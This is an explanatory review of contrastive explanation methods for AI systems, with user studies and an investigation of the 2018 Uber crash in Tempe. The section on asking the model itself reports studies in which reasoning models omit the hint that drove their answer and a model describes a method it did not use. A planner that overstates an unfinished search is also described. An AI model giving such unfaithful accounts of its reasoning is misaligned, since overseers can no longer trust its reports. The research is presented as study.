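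Activation patching also runs into the problem of the two fires. An engineer can copy a component's activations from the altered prompt's run into the original run to test whether the component was necessary, or from the original run into the altered one to test whether it was sufficient. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the output. Overwriting one in the original run changes nothing, so the necessity test fails just as the but-for test does. Restoring either one in the altered run does change the output, so the sufficiency test reveals both. If the model needs both components together, only the necessity test reveals them.

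Backups of this kind exist in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the disabled component's contribution, so a test of necessity would show only the remaining 30 per cent.

The choice of output measure can also change where a model appears to look up facts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models (2023)* patched GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts, and compared two measures, probability and logit difference. With one way of altering the prompt, the relative effect of the last token in the subject's name was 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference.

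Patching can compare whole answers if a model turns each one into a single number. Developers train chatbots using reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *reward-lens (2026)*, a software library for reward models, patches activations between a preferred and a less preferred answer to the same prompt and measures the change in score. An effect of 1 means patching one component removed the whole preference. This can explain why the reward model scored one answer above the other, but not why a chatbot wrote either of them.

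### Graphs of the steps towards a token

Patching shows which components matter but not what they represent. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for drawing the intermediate steps as an *attribution graph*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from the problem that a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. They train a second network to imitate parts of the first using *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable idea. For one prompt, they then connect the active features to one another and to the output. The strength of each connection is:

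A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is how active feature s is, and w(s → t) is the weight linking it to feature t. The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the weak ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by a fifth.

In their example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which begin at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym. "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method holds fixed and does not explain.

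The imitation is imperfect. The largest version built for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as that model for half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers added corrections to make the outputs match exactly for the prompt they were studying, but they note that two systems can reach the same output by different mechanisms. They therefore altered features and checked whether the model responded as the graph predicted. It generally did, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for drawing these graphs, says that they "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

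The graph for "DAG" concerns one output, so it is a factual explanation. The acronym features support "DAG", but they would support any other acronym too. To explain why the model wrote "DAG" rather than "DGA", we would need only the evidence about the order of the letters. Because the effects of the connections add together, an engineer could in principle trace a logit difference, instead of a single logit, through a graph like this.

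### Finding the first wrong token

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, mentioned earlier for its use of LRP, traces logit differences to explain real failures. The researchers collected wrong answers from small open Qwen3 models, using 4 billion parameters for the agent tasks and 0.6 billion for the others. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, to serve as the fact and the foil. They called a pair "clean" if it met strict conditions, and most failures had no clean pair.

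| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures | Failures with a clean pair | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The researchers asked four larger language models to identify the first wrong token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87 to 89 per cent of cases, but on the exact token in only 56 to 74 per cent. This matters because a logit difference is calculated at one exact position, and moving that position by one token changes which choice is being explained.

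The foil then had to pass the *recovery criterion*, a but-for test in which the researchers replaced the wrong token with the foil and checked whether the answer then continued correctly. Without this test, a foil might look better at that point but lead to the same failure a sentence later. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

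The recovery criterion is the main reason for the low rates. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two-thirds of all failures were excluded because no suitable foil could be found. These shares are approximate because the paper's breakdown by stage does not quite match its overall rates. In some of these cases the model may have been unable to finish the task whatever token it was given. In others the mistake may have built up over many steps. Either way, asking why the model chose one token rather than another was the wrong question for most of the failures.

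A looser rule might still work. For each of 12 failures, the researchers tried three other foils, and on average 7.5 of the ten most influential input tokens stayed the same.

For the clean pairs, they divided the logit difference among the input tokens and showed the result as a heatmap. One prompt was a request for a Japanese travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without any commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where the foil was "and". The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted heavily against the comma, but it did so only in the 4-billion-parameter version.

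The researchers call this pattern underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common one on all four benchmarks. The opposite pattern is overweighting an irrelevant token. For example, one coding task required a function that worked whether a or b was the larger number. The small model began the range with "a" instead of the smaller number because of an uninformative "(a" earlier in the prompt. Many failures showed both patterns.

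When the heatmap didn't explain the model's choice, the researchers plotted how the logit difference built up through the layers. In one case, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First", the next word of the instructions, instead of opening the brackets. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both "First" and the brackets. The graph showed that the evidence for the brackets jumped at layer 16 and briefly exceeded the evidence for "First", but "First" gained more in the later layers and ended with a logit 5.25 higher.

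On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone showed a pattern in most of the clean cases. On MATH, many errors stayed unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41. It wrote "1.4" and then 0 instead of 1. All the digits in the problem matter to both answers, so a heatmap can't show where the calculation went wrong. The graph can't either, because it sums all the numbers that represent a token at each layer, and the arithmetic takes place among those numbers. The researchers think explaining such errors would require tracing individual neurons.

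In 60 failures, hiding an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens made the model abandon the wrong token, compared with 3.7 when a simple gradient method scored the tokens. This shows that the highlighted tokens affected the error, although the test did not require the model to switch to the foil. The labels for the patterns are less reliable. Two people who sorted the failures independently agreed on only 39 to 58 per cent of them at first, and on 83 per cent of 24 coding cases after discussing their definitions. Saying that a model underweighted a word means comparing it with a model that worked properly, and people can disagree about what such a model would do.

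The researchers also made that comparison directly by running larger models on the same IFEval failures. When a larger model got the answer right, the instructions now counted against the wrong token, but when it still failed, the scores hardly changed. A larger model's run on the same input is the kind of surrogate that would help in the handcart case.

### Editing the prompt until the answer changes

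Another approach leaves the model closed and treats the whole response as one outcome. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, look for a small edit to the prompt that leads to a sufficiently different response. If x₀ is the original prompt and LLM(x) the response to prompt x, the problem is:

min over x: f(x₀, x), subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

The function f counts the edits, and g scores how much the new response differs from the old one in a way the user cares about. One version of g uses a separate model to estimate how likely the new response is to contradict the original. Another uses a model that predicts which response people would find more helpful, so that the search can look for a less helpful one. Because g scores meaning, rewording alone no longer counts as a change.

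The simpler of their two programs splits the prompt into words or short phrases. It hides each in turn, has another language model fill the gap, and runs the chatbot on each result. If no response differs enough, it keeps the most promising edit and tries again with the remaining words. A 20-word prompt can take up to 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs, and a 400-word document more than 80,000. The full method, CELL, therefore sets a fixed limit on runs and divides them between new edits and improvements to earlier ones.

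In one example, Llama 3.1 answered a question about right-wing conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. When the program removed "right-wing", the model gave the opposite answer. In another, the model gave an informative answer about the most important part of its job but not about the worst part. Luss and colleagues compared CELL with asking a language model to edit the prompt. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred CELL's prompts, which also led to contradictory responses far more often.

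CELL's search for counterfactual explanations is untargeted, so the changed response may not be the foil the user had in mind. Someone who asks why a chatbot recommended surgery rather than physiotherapy might get a prompt edit that makes it recommend no treatment. To target physiotherapy, an engineer could replace g with a score for whether the response recommends it. If the chatbot samples its tokens at random, the engineer should also run the unedited prompt many times, since the chatbot may sometimes recommend physiotherapy without the edit.

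### Planning again with the foil imposed

Explaining a course of action is easier when the system has explicit goals and a model of what its actions do. A *planner* is a program that receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at low cost. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer a question about a plan in four steps:

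1. The user asks why the plan does A rather than B.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint, such as "the plan must include B".
3. It adds the constraint to the original problem, and the planner solves the new problem.
4. The user compares the two plans and can then ask another question.

Their example is a warehouse with six shelves arranged in a loop. A robot called Jerry has to take a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and goes via shelves 4 and 5, which takes 9 units of time. If the user asks why Jerry goes from shelf 4 to shelf 5 rather than avoiding that stretch, the answer is that avoiding it would make the plan worse. The other way round the loop takes 16 units, so either Jerry would have a much longer journey or the other robot would have to do something different.

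This deals with the problem of many wordings, because the foil is a condition that any number of plans can meet. It also makes "rather than not doing A" a sensible foil, because a planner can look for the best plan that avoids A. If the planner always finds the best plan, the difference in quality between the original plan and the new one is exactly how much is lost by requiring the foil. If it doesn't, the new plan may be better than the original, in which case the user has found a mistake.

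Krarup and colleagues also collected 168 questions that 15 people asked about three plans, and classed about 90 per cent of them as contrastive. That figure depends on a generous reading of "contrastive", because in the largest group, 75 questions, the foil was only that the plan should leave out the action. In 35, the foil was a different action.

Any error in the planner's model also affects the comparison. If the warehouse map lacks a shortcut, both plans will lack it too. The user must also phrase the foil in terms the planner can process. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) uses language models to let people question a planner in ordinary conversation, and tests this against an interface with fixed templates.

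Another difficulty is that the planner may find no plan that meets the foil. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* shows how this can mislead. Its program schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies, with penalties for breaking them. When a user asked why Zelda had a certain Saturday off, the program solved the problem again without that day off and reported that every schedule would then break a policy on her preferred days.

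The second question was why Howard was not on the day shift on 8 February. This time the program stopped searching after five seconds and used the best schedule it had found, in which a nurse called Yanni lost her preferred shift. It still reported that "all possible schedules" would violate policies, which an unfinished search can't establish. In a survey of 12 people, five wanted more information about Howard's case.

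*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this gap for systems that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a car's speed. No general procedure can always determine whether a plan exists for problems of this type, so Sarwar adds a separate analysis that tries to prove, within set limits, that no plan can satisfy the foil. Someone looking for a fault needs to know whether the foil is impossible or the planner failed to find a plan that satisfies it.

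### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent works from a tree of goals that its programmers wrote, with one or more ways to achieve each goal. It chooses among these ways based on its current beliefs. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) uses this tree to decide what an explanation can leave out.

In the running example, an agent wants coffee. It can use the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card, go to Ann's office if she is there, or buy a cup at a shop. It takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked simply why it took its own card, it gives six reasons:

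- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, the program gives only two reasons: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The program finds the lowest point in the tree that the fact and the foil share, which is where the agent chose between them. It drops the goals and conditions above that point because they apply equally to both. This procedure implements Lipton's difference condition as a tree search. If the user names no foil, the program combines the answers for every foil that was possible.

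The reasons come from the program that chose the action, so they are much more likely to be faithful than a heatmap. One type of reason is a preference, which the basic method infers from the agent's choice between two available options. "I preferred my own card" therefore adds little to the fact that the agent took that card, unless the programmers have also recorded what makes one option better.

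Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the lengths of the full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive one stopped getting longer. Since the method only removes reasons, its explanations were bound to be shorter, but the result shows that the difference grows with the size of the problem. Comparing lengths can't show whether the program removed the right reasons.

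That was partly the purpose of a user study with two imaginary systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue. Participants read three scenarios about each and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses.

People who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who received full explanations. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 3.5 compared with 3.0 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 compared with 3.17 for the drone. But they did not rate the explanations as better or the level of detail as more suitable. They felt they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios, which could easily be chance. People who received no explanation had median trust scores of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for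 the drone, not significantly different from either group. In two scenarios, they were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received full explanations.

The result for trust needs some caution because Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent, so the analysis selected participants partly by the outcome it was measuring. All the systems in the scenarios also behaved sensibly, so higher trust was appropriate, but the study couldn't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a system that was behaving badly.

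In the side-by-side comparison, people preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the last two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and explained, "I did this because I have a spatula." The program's foil was tossing the pancake in the air, but Winikoff suggests that participants had a different foil in mind. Anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake then rather than later needed to know that the first side was ready, and the program had removed that reason.

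The other scenario has the same flaw. The drone had agreed to guide a rescue worker but flew towards a charging station. It explained that it flew there "instead of charging the battery" because it had not yet arrived. Most people would want to know why it wasn't guiding the rescue worker. Its battery was low, but only the full explanation included that reason.

### Asking the model itself

A language model acting as an agent usually has no goal tree that a program can search. We can still ask the model why it did X rather than Y, but the computation that generates its answer may not have access to whatever produced the action.

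In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether the reasoning that models write before answering mentions what made them choose one answer rather than another. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers knew the hint had made the difference, because they had changed nothing else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Developers have since replaced both models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

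A model can also describe a method it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to the attribution graph, one set of features estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people.

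Neither study asked the model to compare its choice with a named foil. Rastogi's experiments, described earlier, did ask for this comparison, but they gave only mixed support for the models' stated reasons. This evidence provides little basis for accepting a model's explanation of why it chose one option over another without checking it, although some explanations will be correct.

An investigator can treat the answer as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the travel agent says that it booked Tuesday rather than Thursday because the Thursday flights were full. The investigator can check this in the log of its search results. If the flights were full, the investigator can rerun the agent from that step with a seat available on Thursday, repeating the run several times to allow for chance. If the agent still books Tuesday, the stated reason was not enough to explain the choice. If it switches to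 Thursday, the result supports the stated reason, provided that adding an equally prominent but irrelevant line to the search results doesn't have the same effect.

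## Whether contrastive explanations help people

A faithful contrastive explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. It may compare the decision with an alternative the person never had in mind, or it may not help them do anything better. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on members of the public doing small, artificial tasks.

### Working out the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (2026), studied how people fill in a missing foil. They recruited 200 people in the United States and wrote 15 very short stories, three versions of each of five scenarios. In one story, only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and the air conditioning would work better than an open window. Sally then opens the window, and someone asks why.

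One group of participants chose whether they thought the questioner meant "Sally instead of Frank", "opening the window instead of not opening it" or "opening the window instead of turning on the air conditioning". Three other groups read the same stories and chose among the same alternatives, but each group answered a different question. The table shows how closely their answers correlated with the first group's choice of foils, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

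| Question | What it measures | Correlation with chosen foil |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen next? | Expectation before the event | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened? | Similarity | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | Expectation in hindsight | 0.82 |

Expectation in hindsight accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the chosen foils, and adding the other two measures raised this only to 72 per cent. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that hearing what happened changes which alternatives seem likely. At first, Frank seems likely to act because he is the one who is hot. Once Sally has opened the window, readers infer that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour. Her choice of the method that wouldn't work still seems odd, so the air conditioning becomes the natural foil.

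Researchers concluded from one experiment that people infer the foil by considering what the questioner would find surprising once the outcome is known. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because no group rated surprise. It shows that people's guesses follow a pattern, but not how often the guesses are correct, because the questioner was imaginary and there was no true foil. Participants also chose from three foils, whereas someone answering a real question has to think of the possible foils.

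Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same tasks to four language models, running each prompt 50 times. With three options per story, a model choosing at random would match people's favourite foil in about 5 of the 15 stories.

| | Stories in which the favourite foil matched people's | Variation in chosen foils explained by expectation in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 12 of 15 | 31% |
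| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral (7B) | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 5 of 15 | 3% |

The two larger models often chose the same foil as people, but the models' choices were only loosely related to their own answers about what could have happened instead. In a second analysis, which used the individual answers, none of the three measures predicted any model's foils better than treating all the options as equally likely. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a current chatbot could do. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that people who ask a chatbot "why?" state the foil themselves.

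Guessing which foil a user has in mind is easier when a system has few possible foils. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) describes a plug-in for rule-based home automation. When a user asks for an explanation, the plug-in selects the rule that the user most likely expected to apply and uses it as the foil. This worked in four test scenarios, which shows that the method is feasible but not that it usually picks the right foil.

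### Answering the foil people probably had in mind

Another way to find the foil is to learn from data what people usually choose. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues did this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), where participants picked the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, but many people would choose resistance training.

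A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the fact that Natalie could do it indoors and in a group. The contrastive explanation conceded that resistance training might build more muscle, but said that pilates would do more for her flexibility. To find such differences, the program used a model trained on an expert's choices. For each consideration c, it calculated:

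difference(c) = w(c) × [g(c, P) − g(c, Q)]

Here g measures how well an exercise suits the person in that respect, and w is its weight in the expert model. A positive result favours the AI's suggestion P, a negative result favours the foil Q, and the explanation omits results of zero. A language model then turned the explanation into prose.

The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 more, then another five alone. Four of the groups got AI advice on the 14 questions, and the researchers set that advice to be right on 10 of them. The percentages below adjust for how well participants did on the first five questions.

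| Group | Correct on the 14 questions | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 57% | 43% |

On a five-question test afterwards, people who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice scored 8 percentage points higher than those who had seen one-sided explanations, a difference of less than half a question. That difference is statistically significant, but the two-point difference in accuracy during the advice stage is not. Contrast therefore improved people's own skill without measurably worsening their decisions, at least over a single short session. The benefit was uneven. Among those who saw contrasts with the predicted choice, people who scored high on a test of open-minded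 thinking got 52 per cent right afterwards, and the others got 42 per cent.

It is less clear how much the quality of the foil matters. The predicted foil beat the random one by six points, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Using the participant's own choice as the foil did no better than predicting it, even though nothing had to be guessed. This may be partly because participants who had already agreed with the AI received a one-sided explanation, so the own-choice group saw fewer contrasts. That group also felt less competent than the participants who saw a contrast before deciding.

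None of the explanations protected people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58 per cent of the time, whether they saw a one-sided explanation or one with a predicted foil. Across all the groups with AI, people answered 14 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 29 per cent among people without AI. The study's design made this likely, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, so participants compared two wrong answers and tended to choose the better one.

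### Feeling helped, predicting the system and judging it

Participants in this experiment got better at choosing exercises, but investigating an AI system takes other skills, such as predicting what the system will do and judging whether it did the right thing. Having either skill is also different from feeling helped. Among Buçinca and colleagues' participants who had AI advice, the correlation between how competent they felt and how much they learned was 0.01. Likewise, Winikoff found that contrastive explanations raised trust compared with full ones, although people did not rate the contrastive ones as better.

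Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured people's satisfaction and trust separately from their ability to predict a system's decisions. Their 127 participants learned to predict the decisions of an app that estimated whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Some saw counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Others saw causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and the rest saw only the result. Participants predicted better with counterfactual explanations than with the result alone, but no better than with causal explanations. They still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more.

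Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Compared with users who saw no explanations, those who saw contrastive rules thought they understood the app better but were no better at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Yin and Neubig found that adding a foil improved prediction by less than two percentage points.

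The experiment closest to the problem of fault concerns self-driving cars. In *Towards Accountability* (2021), Omeiza, Webb and colleagues showed 101 people pictures of driving scenes with one of four kinds of caption. A "why" caption gave the reason for what the car did, a "why not" caption gave the reason it did not do something else, a "what if" caption stated the result of an action, and a "what" caption only described what the car was doing. Participants then took a 30-question quiz on new scenes without captions, with ten questions each on who had or had not broken a road rule, what the car would do next, and which description best fit a scene.

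People who read "why not" captions scored highest on the quiz, averaging 20.2, compared with 17.8 for "why", 16.1 for "what" and 15.5 for "what if". The "why not" group did significantly better than each of the others on the questions about broken rules. It also did better than the "why" group at predicting the car's behavior. But the "why" group rated its explanations highest, at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for "why not". Changes in people's trust in self-driving cars were unrelated to their quiz scores.

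This is encouraging evidence that contrast helps people identify who was in the wrong, but the captions differed in more than contrast. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" captions ended by emphatically stating the relevant road rule. The "why" captions mentioned the offence but did not spell out the rule in the same way. Participants may have done better simply because they had learned the rules. Knowing the rules might be just what they needed to assign fault, since a rule specifies what the driver or car should have done.

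Spotting a wrong answer from the AI seems to be harder. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment on explanations in general, found that adding explanations raised the rate at which people accepted correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested people who were checking factual claims. Some saw ChatGPT's explanation of its verdict, while others saw its arguments for and against the claim side by side. The paper calls the second format contrastive, although the arguments do not explain why the model chose one verdict over the other. Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided arguments made people more accurate when that explanation was wrong and less accurate when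 it was right. People who saw both sides were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the retrieved evidence. Many participants chose whichever side sounded more convincing.

### What a narrow contrast hides

A contrastive explanation can leave out something that matters. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, by Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, gives the example of Alex eating the cake. Someone who asks why Alex ate it, rather than somebody else, will look for differences between people and ignore differences between foods.

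In a 2020 study, 340 adults looked for patterns in noisy data, where each pattern predicted the outcome only some of the time. Some participants committed to a contrast between the agents, corresponding to the people who might eat the cake, and others to a contrast between the things acted on, corresponding to the foods. The best predictions required noticing more than one kind of pattern, but committing to one contrast made people less likely to discover the other predictive patterns.

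This could mislead an investigator in the handcart case. For example, suppose the car's software fails to recognise these percentages of pedestrians (the figures are invented).

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| No cart | 2% | 6% |
| With a cart | 6% | 18% |

An investigator compares the dead man with a woman whom the same car recognised on the same wet road a minute earlier. She had no cart, so his cart appears to explain the difference. A cart does triple the risk, but so does rain, and the comparison can't show the effect of rain because it was raining in both cases. The investigator would blame the supplier for training the software on too few carts, and might never ask whether the manufacturer should have fitted a sensor that copes better with rain. Comparing the man with someone who pushed a cart along a dry road would raise that question.

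Explaining itself may cause part of this problem. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in two experiments that asking people to explain what they were learning made them look for broad patterns, which hindered their learning when the patterns had exceptions. So dropping the foil and asking only "why?" may not avoid the problem.

Accident investigations have a similar problem. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* examined eight accident investigation manuals and the assumptions each makes about how accidents happen. The causes an investigation finds reflect those assumptions and are typically what people then fix, so a cause outside the manual's scheme is likely to remain. For contrastive explanations, asking about several foils, including some that vary what the first comparison held constant, reduces this risk but takes more work.

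### When a standard sets the foil

A court has less need to guess what anyone expected, because the foil is what the law requires. This avoids the difficulty that Besch and Gerstenberg studied, but an explainer built to find the most surprising contrast may give the wrong one. If the car's engineers know that it often fails to detect people with carts, another failure will not surprise them, but it still falls short of what the car should have done. Conversely, braking hard for a plastic bag may surprise the passengers without breaching any duty.

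What surprises people often also departs from a standard. Besch and Gerstenberg cite research suggesting that people prefer explanations that compare what happened with what should have happened. When people's expectations differ from the standard, the explainer needs the standard itself. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose that in medicine, the foil could be the treatment that official guidelines recommend. A doctor would then learn why the AI departed from the guidelines, which earlier research found clinicians want to know. Buçinca and colleagues did not test such a foil in their experiment, so the gains in skill they found may not carry over to it.

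The finding about hindsight also suggests a danger for courts. In conversation, it is sensible to use the outcome to work out what a questioner means, but a court deciding whether someone was negligent should consider only what that person knew or could have known at the time. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review by Giroux, Coburn, Harley and colleagues (2016), describes how people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was, and how this affects judgments of negligence and medical malpractice, among other areas. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment, based on a criminal case, in which professional judges who knew that harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

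After the handcart crash, for example, it will seem obvious that the manufacturer should have delayed the release, even if no test before the launch revealed a problem.

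## Three failures investigated

### Tempe, 2018

The invented handcart crash resembles a real one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car approached at about 45 mph and hit the woman at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

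The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, so a failure to detect her does not explain why the car drove on rather than braking. The car's records show how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
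| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never had a long enough record under one label to detect that. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

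The NTSB did not fully explain why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage of its report, it blames the lack of a crosswalk, and in another it says only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. A contrastive attribution for "bicycle" rather than "pedestrian" might have helped explain the classification, but the investigators could explain the failure to brake without one. A car can brake for an object it has mislabeled if its software keeps a record of how the object has been moving, and Uber later changed its software to do this.

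The last 1.2 seconds need a separate explanation. At the start of that period, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. Uber had limited the software to 7, although the police found that the car could average about 9 on that road.

When a situation called for harder braking than the limit allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. This delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within the limit still could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

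Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking immediately within that limit would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. To avoid her, the software would have had to predict her path earlier or be allowed to brake much harder.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, tested a real car of the same model using a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided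 the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber also ran a simulation, using its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian, began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact, and avoided her. Like the tests with Volvo's system, this simulation changed the car's system while keeping the scene the same. However, it can't show which of Uber's many software changes prevented the collision, and Uber had an interest in the result.

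#### The operator

The foil for the operator is what an attentive person in her seat would have done. The NTSB estimated that such a person would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

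She told investigators that she had been using the tablet provided for the test. The tablet's records showed no interaction at the time, and a streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

Video from the front of the car made the road look darker than it was. The woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have reacted in time and could have led police to excuse the driver. But when police recreated the scene four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

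#### The company

The investigators also had to explain why Uber tested the car as it did rather than with more protection against mistakes. The table lists four of Uber's choices.

| What Uber did | Safer alternative | Uber's reason | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed emergency braking for a second | Brake at once | False alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres | Removed the delay |
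| Switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Keep it on | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands | Changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on priorities |
| Used one operator per car | Use two | A tablet had simplified the second person's job, and the company could run more cars | Brought back the second operator |
| Rarely reviewed video of operators | Check regularly | None reported | Installed cameras that detect inattention as it happens |

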